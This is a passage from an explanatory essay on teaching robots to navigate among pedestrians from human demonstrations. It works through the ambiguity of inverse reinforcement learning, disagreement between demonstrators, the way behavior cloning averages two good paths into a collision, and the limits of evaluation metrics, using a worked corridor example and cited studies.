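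The tests don't show that S-MEDIRL learned to yield, because the simulated person never backs off and always has priority. If the demonstrations were like that too, at least three rewards would fit them: one for letting people through first, one for going second, and one for staying out of the doorway while anything is moving in it. These would lead to different behavior if a person stopped and waved the robot through, and two robots that had both learned to go second would wait for each other indefinitely. Kathuria and colleagues acknowledge a separate limit. The method assumes good demonstrations, and they find "good" hard to define because it differs between tasks.

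### Two ambiguities in one corridor

The invented corridor is simple enough to work out such ambiguities in full. The weight of 2 for keeping right depends on an assumption about how careful the 100 walkers are. To make it explicit, multiply the reward by a number β that stands for rationality:

P(right) = exp(βθ) / (exp(βθ) + 1).

When β is large, people nearly always take the better option, and when β is close to 0, they choose almost at random. The recordings determine only the product βθ, which has to be about 2. Careless walkers (β = 0.5) with a strong preference (θ = 4) therefore take the better option about 88 times out of 100, and so do careful walkers (β = 2) with a mild preference (θ = 1).

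This matters when a robot has to trade keeping right against something else, but not when it only has to pick a side, because the right is better either way. Suppose an engineer has set the penalty for delay at 1 point per second. A robot that has learned a preference of 4 points for the right will wait up to four seconds for a gap there, while one that has learned a preference of 1 point will wait up to one.

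The difficulty goes away if the penalty for delay is estimated from the same walkers. Suppose that in another corridor keeping right takes two seconds longer, and exactly half of them do it. Then they value keeping right as much as saving two seconds, however careful they are, because β multiplies both sides of the comparison.

The other ambiguity concerns what people are responding to. Suppose that every recorded walker met somebody coming the other way, and that this person was always on the walker's left. A preference for the right-hand side and a preference for keeping clear of oncoming people then recommend the same thing. If the weights are θ₁ for keeping right and θ₂ for keeping clear, the recordings determine only their sum, which is again about 2. The different ways of splitting it lead to these shares of walkers keeping right:

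| Weight on keeping right | Weight on keeping clear | Oncoming person on the left | Empty corridor | Oncoming person on the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 73% | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 88% | 50% | 12% |

The weights in all three rows produce the same behavior in every recorded situation. They produce different behavior in an empty corridor, and differ most when somebody approaches on the unusual side, where a robot with the first row's weights usually heads straight for that person. Vulcan, Johnson and Kuipers's robotic wheelchair, kept a separate tally for each arrangement of people around it, so it could have distinguished these preferences if its corridors were sometimes empty.

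A fitting program that starts with both weights at zero will end up with the weights in the middle row. The two features always have the same value in the recordings, so each correction raises both weights by the same amount. The resulting prediction of 73% for an empty corridor comes entirely from the starting weights, not from any observation.

The maximum-entropy principle ensures a unique distribution over paths, as the corridor shows, but the reward weights are unique only if the recorded features vary independently enough. Ziebart and colleagues claimed only that the distribution is unique. Some roboticists claim more. In *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Real World Unstructured Pedestrian Crowds*, Chandra, Karnan and colleagues (2024) write that the principle "ensures a unique solution to the reward recovery problem". They predicted pedestrians' movements at a busy campus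 intersection more than twice as well as a version that gives everyone the same reward. But all the rewards that fit make the same predictions for scenes like the recorded ones, so accurate predictions there don't show which one is right.

### What unlimited recordings leave open

More data would not help with the corridor's second ambiguity unless some of it came from a different situation. Some ambiguities would remain even then. The best known is potential shaping, which adds a term to the reward:

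R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

*s* is the current state (who is where), *a* is the action, and *s′* is the next state. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Φ can be any function that assigns a number to each state, as long as it is 0 where the task ends.

In the discounted sum of rewards along a path, the γΦ(s′) from each step cancels the −Φ(s) from the next. Only −Φ of the starting state remains, and it is the same for every path from that state. The differences between the paths' totals therefore don't change, and neither does the best behavior.

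Take a walker who enters the corridor, steps into the right or left half, and then reaches the exit, with γ = 0.9. These three rewards differ only by potential shaping:

| | Reward A | Reward B | Reward C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepping into the right half | 2 | −2.5 | 2 |
| Stepping into the left half | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reaching the exit from the right half | 10 | 15 | 0 |
| Reaching the exit from the left half | 10 | 10 | 0 |
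| **Total by the right** | 11 | 11 | 2 |
| **Total by the left** | 9 | 9 | 0 |

The right is better by 2 in every column, so all three rewards predict that 88% keep right. But someone who inspected reward B would conclude that people dislike the right-hand side, and someone who inspected reward C would conclude that they don't care about getting to the exit. Strictly, the shaping that produces C also subtracts 1 point for each moment spent standing still. But if nobody in the recordings stood still, the data contain no evidence of that penalty, and a learner that assigns zero to anything it hasn't observed would leave it out. A robot with the resulting reward would have no reason to leave the corridor.

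*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, by Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), works out exactly what remains ambiguous about a reward even with unlimited data, which depends on how people choose. If they always choose perfectly, an observer can't detect any change to the reward that leaves the same actions best. For example, if all 100 walkers kept right, the observer would learn that they prefer the right but not how strongly. If they make mistakes in the exponential pattern, and the observer knows β, the frequency of the mistakes reveals the strength of the preference. Even then, the observer can't detect potential shaping, or learn from recordings of paths about situations that can't arise from the starting points.

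Another ambiguity remains when actions have uncertain results. Suppose steering right works nine times in ten, and otherwise the robot stays where it is because somebody is in the way. The recordings constrain only the average reward for trying. A reward of 2 for succeeding and 0 for failing averages 1.8, and so does a reward of 1 for succeeding and 9 for failing. In a busier corridor, where steering right works half the time, these averages become 1 and 5. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the chances of the outcomes change, a reward that fits the old place perfectly can average any value in the new one. This ambiguity arises only if the reward can vary with the outcome of an action as well as the action itself, so a designer can rule it out by using a reward that ignores the outcome.

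*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends these results from finite lists of states to more general spaces, which matters for pedestrians because they don't move on a grid. For a fixed starting distribution and fixed rules of movement, it proves that two rewards produce the same behavior exactly when they differ only by potential shaping and by changes to events that never occur. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes the failure to identify a single reward as "a fact about the model" and not a quirk of any particular estimation method.

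*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for all the rewards that fit a given policy π in the maximum-entropy setting:

r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + ν(s) − γ E[ν(s′)],

where E is the average over the states that may follow. The function ν stands for how good each state is, and for any ν there is exactly one reward that fits. Choosing ν = 0 everywhere leaves r = log π, so that the reward for doing something is simply the logarithm of how often people do it. In the corridor this is −0.13 for keeping right and −2.12 for keeping left, which differ by 2 as they should. So a program can fit a reward perfectly and learn nothing beyond what a tally would have shown.

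Researchers add a rule to choose one reward from the many that fit. Economists can set the reward of a reference action, such as standing still, to always be zero. *Efficient Reward Identification* looks for rewards that are mostly zero or have some other simple structure. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a least-squares criterion to single out one reward and studies how well data can recover it. These rules make the calculation well defined, but they don't guarantee that the chosen reward is the true one. In the table above, a preference for zeros would pick reward C, in which walkers don't care about the exit.

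The ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits leads to the same behavior, as Skalse and colleagues point out. Rewards A, B and C would all send a robot down that corridor in the same way, so someone using the robot only there doesn't need to know which is right. The ambiguity between keeping right and keeping clear is therefore a more serious problem than potential shaping, at least while the robot plans over whole paths and the rules of movement stay the same.

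### When nobody knows how rational the walkers are

All of these results assume that the observer knows how people turn their preferences into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They model a person as a reward *R* and a planner *p* that turns the reward into a policy. The planner includes all of the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy, π = p(R), and has to infer both *R* and *p* from it.

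Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward R, some planner produces π when given R. To prove it, let p be the planner that produces π whatever reward it receives. Then p(R) = π for every R. Watching people, however long, therefore can't by itself rule out any reward.

They then give three pairs that fit any policy:

- The person wants nothing (*R* = 0), and the planner produces π regardless.
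- The reward is 1 for whatever π does in each situation and 0 for anything else, and the planner greedily takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The reward is −1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the action with the *lowest* immediate reward.

In the corridor, the first pair describes people who keep right purely out of habit. The second describes people who, at each moment, want to do exactly what they are doing. The third describes people who hate everything they do but choose it anyway. The first is somewhat plausible, since keeping to one side is partly a habit. The second resembles what a flexible network might learn if it produces a new reward map every moment and looks only a few steps ahead.

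If a sensible pair (*p*, *R*) fits the walk, so does the pair with the reward reversed and a planner that reverses it back. In the corridor formula, β = −1 and θ = −2 still multiply to 2, so people who dislike the right and reliably pick the worse option also keep right 88% of the time.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to show that preferring the simplest explanation does not identify the right pair of planner and reward. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Running the planner on the reward in any fitting pair produces the policy and takes very little extra code, so the policy is hardly more complex than the simplest fitting pair. A few more lines of code turn the policy into any of the three degenerate pairs, so these are about as simple as any explanation can be. The mirror image needs only a couple of minus signs,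 so it is about as simple as the original.

A sensible explanation is probably longer because it has to specify where people go wrong and by how much, for example why an irrelevant number influences what they will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible explanation is longer but don't prove it, and they admit that someone could contrive a programming language in which it is short. The mirror image doesn't depend on this claim, and it is more troubling because its reward is exactly reversed.

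This ambiguity doesn't matter for a robot that only predicts or copies walkers, because every pair gives the same 88%. It matters when a machine pursues the inferred reward with a better planner than people have, which is one of the main reasons for learning a reward instead of copying. A competent robot with the mirror-image reward would keep left. The loss can also be large. Using a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever a machine does, there is a possible reward under which its loss is at least half the worst-case loss.

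### Narrowing the choice

Varied situations help with many of the ambiguities, but not all. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two small grid worlds with the same features in different layouts. Even unlimited teaching in the first left a range of rewards, some of which failed in the second, while teaching in the second determined a reward that worked in both. So it matters which situations a robot sees, and a week of recordings from an ordinary corridor may teach it less than an hour from one that is sometimes empty. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a 2022 proof that if actions lead to sufficiently different results in different environments, the learned reward will transfer, even if the data never determine it completely.

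The hallway experiment by Goyal and colleagues shows roughly what such variation can reveal about walking. When the robot gave no signal, 76% of passes were on the usual side, which corresponds to a weight of about 1.2 on that side if the robot's position had no influence. When the robot chose its side at random, the share fell to 51%, which in the corridor model requires a weight of about 5 on keeping clear. This estimate is shaky, because a result of 56% would have given about 3 and the model ignores how the person and the robot adjusted to each other. But in both cases keeping clear has a much larger weight than the usual side, which recordings of orderly traffic could not have shown.

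People also respond to each other, which makes their rewards harder to infer. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) studies agents who choose their best response to someone else's behavior. It can be impossible to recover the exact reward from one fixed pair of policies, so the paper instead looks for a reward under which the responses stay approximately the same. This goal suits a robot, which mostly needs to know how people will react to it.

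Observing people in more varied situations doesn't get around Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. An observer who knows what people do in every possible corridor still knows only their policy, and the same degenerate planner-reward pairs fit it.

Other kinds of feedback can cover situations that recordings miss. An experimenter could show people two clips of a robot in an empty corridor, one with the robot on the left and one with it on the right, and ask which they prefer. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources always reduces the ambiguity if each reveals something the other misses, but they also find that most sources miss similar information in a single environment. If people judge all possible fragments of paths and make mistakes in the exponential pattern, unlimited comparisons determine the reward completely except for impossible events. That result relies heavily on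 the assumed pattern of mistakes, because comparisons from perfectly consistent judges would reveal only the order of the options and not how far apart they are.

The remaining option is to make explicit assumptions about human error, which Armstrong and Mindermann consider necessary. They call these assumptions normative because they concern what people want and what counts as a mistake, and observation alone can't supply them. They point out that people constantly judge one another's aims and errors, and often agree, so people must already share such assumptions. For instance, nobody who sees two pedestrians step the same way three times in a row thinks they want to block each other. Walking is an easy case because most people agree that walkers want to arrive without colliding, and this assumption rules out the mirror-image reward. People agree less about someone who drifts across the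 corridor while reading a phone, who may be making a mistake or may not mind.

The inferred reward also depends on how people are assumed to make errors. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch. In their model, a third of people take each route. In a rival model, where people choose step by step, half take the separate route and a quarter take each of the others. If a camera recorded a third of people on each route, fitting the rival model would suggest that people like the separate route less, while fitting Ziebart's model would show no preference.

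*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes improving such models by adding known human biases by hand or by learning the pattern of errors from data. It also examines how wrong a model can be before the inferred reward goes wrong. Its successor, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), concludes that it will never be realistic to remove ambiguity and wrong assumptions entirely, "except possibly in very narrow domains".

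Choosing a side in a corridor may be one of those domains, because an experimenter can empty the corridor, vary the side on which people approach, and measure what a second of delay is worth to them, and few people would dispute the remaining assumptions. But the calculation still treats the hundred walkers as one person choosing a hundred times. If 88 always keep right and 12 always keep left, a weight of 2 describes none of them.

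## Demonstrators who do not agree

If a camera films 100 people once each and 88 keep right, each person might keep right about 88% of the time, or 88 might always keep right and 12 always keep left. In the first case, a robot that always kept right would be doing what everyone there usually does. In the second, some people consistently keep left, so the robot's builders have to decide whom to copy. To distinguish the two cases, they need several recordings of each person, labeled with that person's identity.

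### Four people steering two robots

For *Socially CompliAnt Navigation Dataset (SCAND)* (Karnan, Nair and colleagues, 2022), four demonstrators, including the paper's first two authors, used a joystick to steer two robots around the campus of the University of Texas at Austin. The robots were Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot and Clearpath's wheeled Jackal. The recordings cover 138 trips, 8.7 hours and 25 miles. The demonstrators went out at busy times, on pavements, roads and lawns and inside buildings, and on two game days they drove the robots near the football stadium. They walked about two meters behind the robot and did not interact with the crowd.

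Recordings like these have an advantage over footage of people walking, because they show what a robot can do and how people respond to one. But passers-by could see a person with a joystick following the robot, and may have trusted it more for that reason. Karnan and colleagues call all the trips socially compliant, meaning that the robot moved in ways the people around it accept, but this is the demonstrators' own judgment. The researchers collected ratings of a robot trained on the data, but not of the demonstrations.

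They also tagged each trip with the kinds of encounter it contained. The robot moved with the foot traffic on 74 trips, passed people in conversation on 38 and overtook somebody on 14. It went around a blind corner on only six trips and crossed a queue on six.

### Can a network tell who was steering?

Karnan and colleagues tested whether there is more than one socially compliant way to move through a scene. They took 16 trips that two of the demonstrators had made along the same campus road, trained a neural network on ten-second clips from 12 of them, and used it to identify who was steering in clips from the other four. Each clip included laser scans of the surroundings, the robot's positions, the path the demonstrator took next, motion-sensor readings and joystick values. The network was right 74.48% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. The researchers conclude that, since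 both demonstrators drove in a socially compliant way, there must be more than one such way.

The inputs weaken this argument because the network had the joystick values, and two people can push a joystick differently without treating pedestrians differently. Karnan and colleagues present 74% as impressive because many ten-second clips contain no interaction that would distinguish the two demonstrators, but this may instead be a reason for suspicion. If the network recognized the demonstrator in every clip with such an interaction and guessed in the rest, about 49% of the clips must have contained one for it to reach 74.48%, and more if it sometimes missed them. If such interactions were rarer than that, the network must have been using something else.

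Four test trips are also very few. An average trip lasted just under four minutes, so four trips contain about 90 separate clips, but clips from one trip share the same weather, crowd and mood. A network that labeled every clip from three trips correctly and every clip from the fourth wrongly would score about 75%. Someone who guessed by tossing a coin once per trip would get at least three of the four right 31% of the time. The paper does not report how the errors were spread over the trips.

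Even if the network detected a real difference in how the two demonstrators behaved around people, the difference might only be one of style. One may swing out early to pass somebody and the other late, and each may think the other's driving is polite. To find out whether they disagreed about what is acceptable, the researchers could have shown each demonstrator the other's clips and asked whether anything in them was rude. They could also have tested the network on clips with nobody nearby. If it still recognized the demonstrator 74% of the time, its accuracy would have had little to do with manners.

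The paper's conclusion is almost certainly true, since anyone can walk around a standing person on either side. But the classifier adds little evidence for it and doesn't show that the demonstrators disagreed about anything.

### When people judge the same scene

Researchers have found disagreement more directly by asking several people about the same scene. For *A Graph Neural Network to Model Disruption in Human-Aware Robot Navigation* (2021), four people answered two questions about samples of robot behavior. Each pair scored at least 609 of the same samples, and each person scored 200 samples twice. On one question, people's repeated scores matched almost perfectly, while different people's scores matched well but less closely. Some of the variation therefore comes from consistent differences between people, as in the crowd where 12 people always keep left, and not just from carelessness.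 Agreement was generally lower on the other question, which the paper attributes to differing views on how a robot should move to reach its goal efficiently.

People can also disagree about what is happening in a scene before they consider manners. In *SocialNav-SUB*, Munje, Tang and colleagues (2025) asked at least five people multiple-choice questions about each of 60 crowded 2.5-second scenes from SCAND. The questions covered where people were, how they were moving, and whether and how the robot and the pedestrians were responding to each other. The respondents often disagreed, even though they all saw the same images with the pedestrians numbered.

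Bachiller-Burgos, Bernardet and colleagues (2025) faced the same problem in *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking* when training a program to score robots as people would. They had 49 people watch robot trips, mostly simulated, and rate each on a slider from "extremely bad" to "extremely good". They set aside 15 people who had skipped some of the control questions, then checked whether the other 34 were consistent with themselves and with the group. Eight people were too inconsistent with themselves and six were too far from the average opinion, which left 22 after both groups were removed. These counts add up only if two people failed both checks, so the researchers presumably removed four people only because they disagreed with the others.

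The four excluded raters may have been careless, since the first check required very little consistency. The check against the group was also lenient, so nobody failed it over a small difference of opinion. But Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues describe the aim as removing "erratic and atypical ratings". Unlike an erratic rating, which is noise, an atypical one may be the considered view of someone the robot will meet. A scoring program trained on the remaining 22 people will make robots look less controversial than they are.

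### Why the average of two good paths can be a bad one

Disagreement can do damage even when every demonstrator behaves well. Suppose a pedestrian is standing in the middle of a wide path. One demonstrator steers the robot past 0.8 m to the left, and another passes 0.8 m to the right. Behavior cloning often trains a policy to make the average squared error as small as possible. If *x* is the robot's sideways position as it passes, with left negative and right positive, and half the demonstrations go each way, this error is

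½(x + 0.8)² + ½(x − 0.8)² = x² + 0.64.

The error is smallest at x = 0, where the pedestrian is standing. A policy that copied one demonstrator exactly would have an error of 1.28, twice that of the path through the pedestrian.

An uneven split helps, but less than one might expect. If the robot and the pedestrian are each half a meter wide, their centers have to be at least 0.5 m apart:

| Demonstrations passing on the right | Average position | Gap between robot and pedestrian |
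|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 m | collision |
| 70% | 0.32 m to the right | collision |
| 88% | 0.61 m to the right | 0.11 m |
| 100% | 0.80 m to the right | 0.30 m |

The average path hits the pedestrian unless at least 81% of the demonstrations pass on the same side. With a split of 88 to 12, the robot passes 11 centimeters from the pedestrian, although every demonstrator left 30 centimeters.

Averaging is harmless when everything between two good choices is also good. If one demonstrator passes on the left at 0.7 m and another passes on the left at 0.9 m, nobody will mind a robot that passes on the left at 0.8 m. Averaging is harmful when the middle is worse than either choice, which can happen with speed as well as position. If one demonstrator stops to let someone cross and another continues at 1.2 m/s, the average is 0.6 m/s, and the person crossing can't tell whether a robot moving at that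 speed is giving way.

A cloned robot may still avoid the pedestrian, because the policy chooses a new action several times a second. Once the robot has drifted a little to the left, it is in positions that only the left-passing demonstrator visited, so the policy steers it farther left. A collision is more likely if the robot stays in the middle until it is close to the pedestrian, because no demonstrator was ever there and the policy has nothing to copy.

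Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Navigation from Multimodal Demonstrations with Geometric Candidate Modes*, tested this in a simulation with stationary obstacles. A planning program that could see the whole map supplied about 10,000 demonstration paths, while the learners could see only a three-meter square around the robot. Behavior cloning reached the goal in 43% of tests with obstacle counts used in training, and in 20% of tests on new maps with other obstacle counts. Almost all the failures were collisions. Peng and colleagues think averaging is the likely cause, but say they have not proved it for each collision.

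The problem doesn't always appear. Karnan and colleagues trained a policy on SCAND by minimizing squared error and tested it with 14 people, in one scenario where the person stood in the robot's way and another where the two approached head-on. On a scale of 1 to 5, people rated it 4.39 for social compliance and 4.71 for safety, against 2.86 and 2.89 for a standard planner. The policy may have avoided the problem partly because it received the standard planner's proposed path as an input, which could have settled which side to pass on. The demonstrators may also have usually chosen the same side, since Karnan and colleagues warn that the data could contain regional habits such as staying to the right and overtaking on the left. Karnan later acknowledged in the dissertation that the policy wrongly assumes each scene has a single right behavior.

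### Ways to keep the options apart

One remedy, which Karnan recommends, is a policy that represents several options at once. For the standing pedestrian, a mixture of two bell curves would do:

p(x) = w₁ N(x; −0.8, σ²) + w₂ N(x; 0.8, σ²).

Here N is a bell curve with the given center and variance, and the weights w₁ and w₂ are the shares of demonstrations that go left and right. The robot draws a position from this distribution, so it nearly always ends up near one of the two good paths. A diffusion policy, which starts from random numbers and refines them into an action step by step, can similarly represent several options without anyone specifying how many there are.

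However, the robot has to stick to its choice. If it picked a side by coin flip at each step, it would pick the same side ten times in a row only once in 512 attempts, and otherwise it would zigzag toward the pedestrian. Real policies switch sides less often, because the robot soon drifts toward one side, which makes that side the more likely choice. But Peng and colleagues tested two policies that represent several options, one of them a diffusion policy, and both still collided in 55% to 81% of trials. They also changed direction abruptly 1.5 to 3.4 times per 100 steps, compared with at most 0.2 for the policies that average. Two routes that diverge later can begin with nearly the same movement, so the recorded movements alone may not show that there are two routes.

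Peng and colleagues did much better by making the choice explicit. Their program first uses the positions of the obstacles to find the gaps the robot could go through. One network then picks a gap, taking its previous pick into account, and another steers toward it. This robot reached the goal in more than 95% of tests on both kinds of map. A single network that received the same list of gaps but didn't have to pick one succeeded in only 26% of tests on one kind of map and 11% on the other. In another version, the steering network ignored the demonstrated movements and learned only to head for the chosen gap. It succeeded 98% of the time, although its paths were 7% to 9% longer. So the demonstrations were useful mainly for choosing a route and making it shorter, at least when there were no people to avoid.

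Another remedy is to copy only one demonstrator. This gives the robot a consistent style, but SCAND would then supply only about two hours of data if its four demonstrators shared the work equally, and somebody would have to justify the choice. Some inconsistency would also remain, since the same person may pass on the left one day and on the right the next. *SoGuDiff* (2026) keeps all the demonstrations and labels them by style. A planning program generates the demonstrations from documented conventions and keeps several distinct good paths for each scene instead of only the best one. Style settings then control, for example, how much room the robot leaves, from about 0.5 m to about 3.7 m. The trained policy sometimes exaggerated the differences between styles. Labels prevent the styles from being mixed together, but someone still has to choose the setting, and it usually won't be the pedestrians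 it affects.

A majority vote works well for a convention, such as which side to pass on. It works less well for distance, because a vote ignores how much each person cares. Suppose seven of ten pedestrians don't mind a robot passing at half a meter and three find that frightening. Half a meter wins the vote, although the seven would lose almost nothing if the robot kept farther away.

Munje and colleagues use a softer version of majority voting to score answers about their scenes. An answer's score is the number of people who gave it divided by the number who gave the most common answer. If three of five people think the robot is yielding and two think it isn't, the majority answer earns 1 and the minority answer earns 2/3. If all five agree, any other answer earns 0. A minority answer loses little credit when people are divided. That seems right for questions about what is going on in a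 short clip, where a split often means that it is unclear. It would be less suitable for questions about rudeness, where a split of three to two may mean that the robot has offended two people out of five.

### Several acceptable answers

*MAction-SocialNav* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that each scene has one right answer. Two people annotated each of its 789 scenes with a ranked list of acceptable actions. The six possible actions are moving forward, forward-left or forward-right, turning left or right, and stopping. The annotators first removed any action that would cause a collision or take the robot where it can't drive. They ranked the rest by whether they kept a comfortable distance from people, and then by how much progress they made. For the standing pedestrian, both forward-left and forward-right would be on the list, so a robot could choose either without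 penalty. Because the actions are discrete, the two can't be averaged into a third.

Wang and colleagues then trained a small model that takes in an image and produces such a list. Its first choice was acceptable in 60 of 79 test scenes (76%), but the whole list was acceptable in only 47. The first choice was acceptable in 27 of 29 easy scenes, 18 of 29 medium ones and 15 of 21 difficult ones. A robot would most need to know its alternatives in the difficult scenes, but the whole list was acceptable in only 6 of them.

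The lists allow for variety, but they don't measure disagreement. Wang and colleagues wrote the rule that determines the ranking, and they don't report how often the two annotators agreed. The rule includes stopping only when it is necessary or as a fallback, so someone who likes to pause and let others go first would often find no matching answer. The six actions also can't specify how much room to leave or how fast to go, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

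### Scoring a robot against one recorded path

Demonstrators' differences also matter when researchers test a finished robot. Raj, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Social Robot Navigation*, define a robot's behavior as socially compliant if it stays close to what the demonstrator did. For each moment in SCAND, they set a goal 10 m farther along the demonstrator's route, let a planner compute a path to it, and compare the two paths. Their measure is the Hausdorff distance. For every point on either path, it takes the distance to the nearest point on the other path, and then reports the largest of these:

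d(A, B) = max { max_a min_b |a − b|, max_b min_a |a − b| },

where *a* runs over the points of path A and *b* over the points of path B.

One comparison covered four existing planners, none of which had learned from SCAND. The best was move_base, a standard planner that has no social component and treats people as obstacles. It came within 1 m of the demonstrator's path in over 80% of scenes. The planners deviated by more than 3 m in roughly 5% of scenes. In Karnan's dissertation, two planners designed for moving among people came within 1 m in about 75% of scenes, and move_base dropped to 60% with an added layer that keeps it away from people. By this measure, the planners that accounted for people were less compliant than move_base alone.

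The standing pedestrian example shows how such a result can arise. The straight line through the pedestrian is 0.8 m from either demonstrator's path, so it would count as compliant with a threshold of 1 m. The two demonstrators' paths can be as much as 1.6 m apart, so if the researchers used one as the standard, the other would fail. The standard planner would not take the straight line, because it avoids obstacles. But a cloned policy that had averaged the two demonstrations might, and it would score well.

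The Hausdorff distance also ignores time. A robot that waits for a woman with a pram to pass and one that cuts in front of her get the same score if they travel along the same line. The dissertation explains that most planners of this kind produce a path without precise timing. When Karnan compared speeds and steering commands instead, move_base matched the demonstrator in 60% of cases. Other common measures penalize harmless differences in timing. Mavrogiannis and colleagues describe the average displacement error, which compares the positions of the robot and the person at the same moments. If the person walked at 1.2 m/s and the robot paused politely for two seconds before following the same line at the same speed, it would stay 2.4 m behind.

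Mavrogiannis and colleagues had already objected in 2021 that comparing a robot with recordings can penalize behavior that is different but just as good. The method assumes that the recorded person chose the best path, but they may not have, and a scene probably has more than one best path. Raj and colleagues accept in a footnote that the demonstration may not be the only compliant behavior, so a deviation from it isn't necessarily a failure. According to the dissertation, this is why they also asked people to rate the robots.

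### A hybrid planner and its ratings

Raj and colleagues next compared the standard planner, move_base, with a policy cloned from SCAND. On SCAND scenes held out from training, the cloned policy stayed closer to the demonstrators. They then collected new demonstrations in a laboratory, where the robot met people head-on, crossed their path or followed them. The cloned policy did much worse on these, but move_base did about as well as before. Karnan's dissertation notes that the cloned policy again did better than move_base in the most challenging of the new scenes. The cloned policy may therefore have learned something useful about difficult encounters while being unreliable in easy ones that looked unfamiliar.

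Raj and colleagues built a hybrid planner that switches between move_base and a cloned policy trained only on scenes where move_base had strayed from what a demonstrator did. A classifier estimates whether move_base is likely to stay close to what a demonstrator would do. If so, the robot follows move_base, and otherwise it follows the cloned policy. In tests on recordings, the hybrid did about as well as the better of the two programs on both familiar and new scenes. On real robots it needed extra rules, which the team tuned for each robot and location. The robot switched programs only after the classifier had favored the change over several steps, and it went back to move_base for a while whenever it came too close to an obstacle.

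For the ratings, they ran a Jackal at George Mason University and a Spot in Austin. In each scenario, ten people met all three programs five times each and answered four or five questions after every run, such as whether the robot had made room for them. These are the average scores out of 5:

| | move_base | Cloned policy | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jackal, head-on | 2.66 | 3.63 | 4.04 |
| Jackal, crossing | 3.98 | 2.49 | 4.06 |
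| Jackal, doorway | 4.08 | 2.84 | 3.89 |
| Spot, head-on | 3.73 | 3.41 | 3.70 |
| Spot, crossing | 2.72 | 3.13 | 3.48 |
| Spot, doorway | 3.29 | 3.54 | 3.82 |

The hybrid has the highest score in four of the six rows. However, in the Jackal's crossing and doorway tests it used move_base most of the time, so the two programs behaved nearly the same. Their scores in those tests still differ by 0.08 and 0.19, so differences of that size are probably noise. The hybrid clearly beat move_base in the other three rows where it scored higher, by 0.5 to 1.4 points. It also never scored badly, whereas each of the other programs scored below 3 in at least two rows.

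The cloned policy did considerably worse here than in the earlier test by Karnan and colleagues, where people much preferred it to move_base. Both tests included a Spot approaching people head-on, but the two programs ranked in the opposite order. The policies differed between the tests, and so did the questions. The earlier test asked how considerate the robot was and how safe people felt, while the later one asked about particular behaviors, such as whether the robot had nearly collided with them. A single rating of a single policy is therefore not much firmer evidence than a distance score.

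### What a high score leaves out

A planner with no social norms built in matched the demonstrators in over 80% of scenes. Raj and colleagues emphasize that such a planner can often produce socially compliant paths, but the main reason seems to be that most scenes don't require social norms. A robot that moves along a pavement with the foot traffic has little room to do anything unusual, especially when the researchers place its goal on the demonstrator's own route. In the dissertation, Karnan also says that most scenes need no specialized policy. Francis and colleagues point out that some moments of a trip matter more than others for how well a robot behaves socially.

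A high overall score is therefore weak evidence about the scenes that do test norms. Raj and colleagues looked at 50 of the scenes where planners strayed by more than 3 m and found that these often required reasoning such planners can't do. In one, the robot had to move carefully forward after a person on its left passed. Even these scenes are an imperfect test, because a planner that passed a group on the other side could end up more than 3 m away without bothering anyone. It would be more informative to report scores separately for the encounters that Karnan and colleagues tagged, and to ask the people in them what they thought.

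Queues are rare enough that how a robot handles them barely affects its total score. Six SCAND trips cross one. If each crossing took ten seconds, they would add up to one minute in 8.7 hours, so a robot that barged through every queue would lose about 0.2% of its score. The demonstrators might also disagree with other people about what the robot should do at a queue. Raj and colleagues describe a scene in which it should approach a waiting line carefully and expect people to make room. At the airport café that Brown and colleagues filmed, doing the same was a blunder. A line across a campus path may leave no other way through, while a robot can go around the end of one at a café.

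## Conventions that change with place, situation and robot

Whether a robot should edge through a line of people or go around it depends on where the line is, so "don't cut through queues" is only part of the rule. A norm is easier to handle as a function, which takes a situation and a context and returns the behavior that people expect:

expected behavior = f(situation, context).

The situation is what the robot's sensors can measure, such as the width of a corridor and where people are in it. The context is the place, culture, task and kind of robot, much of which the sensors can't pick up. Francis and colleagues give the example of a daycare center and an office with identical floor plans. A robot may have to drive more slowly in the daycare center because of the children.

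Learning goes wrong when the recordings leave out the context. Suppose researchers film 100 walkers in a country where 85% keep right and 100 in a country where 15% do, then combine the clips without noting the country. In the combined data, 100 people keep right and 100 keep left, as if neither country had a convention. Maximum entropy IRL would give keeping right a weight of ln(0.85/0.15), or about 1.7, in the first country and −1.7 in the second, but 0 for the combined data. A robot that chose its side by this weight would follow the local custom half the time. Filming more people in the same way would make the researchers more confident in the wrong weight.

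An uneven mixture is harder to notice. With 300 walkers from the first country and 100 from the second, 67.5% keep right, which looks like a mild convention. A robot that followed it would keep right everywhere, even though 85% of people in the second country keep left.

The 85% figure is invented but realistic. *Virtual Sensing and Virtual Reality* describes an experiment in which pairs of people had to avoid each other in a narrow corridor, and 81% of them moved to the right. In a virtual copy of the corridor, 95% did. People show this preference only when avoiding one another, not when walking around a stationary object.

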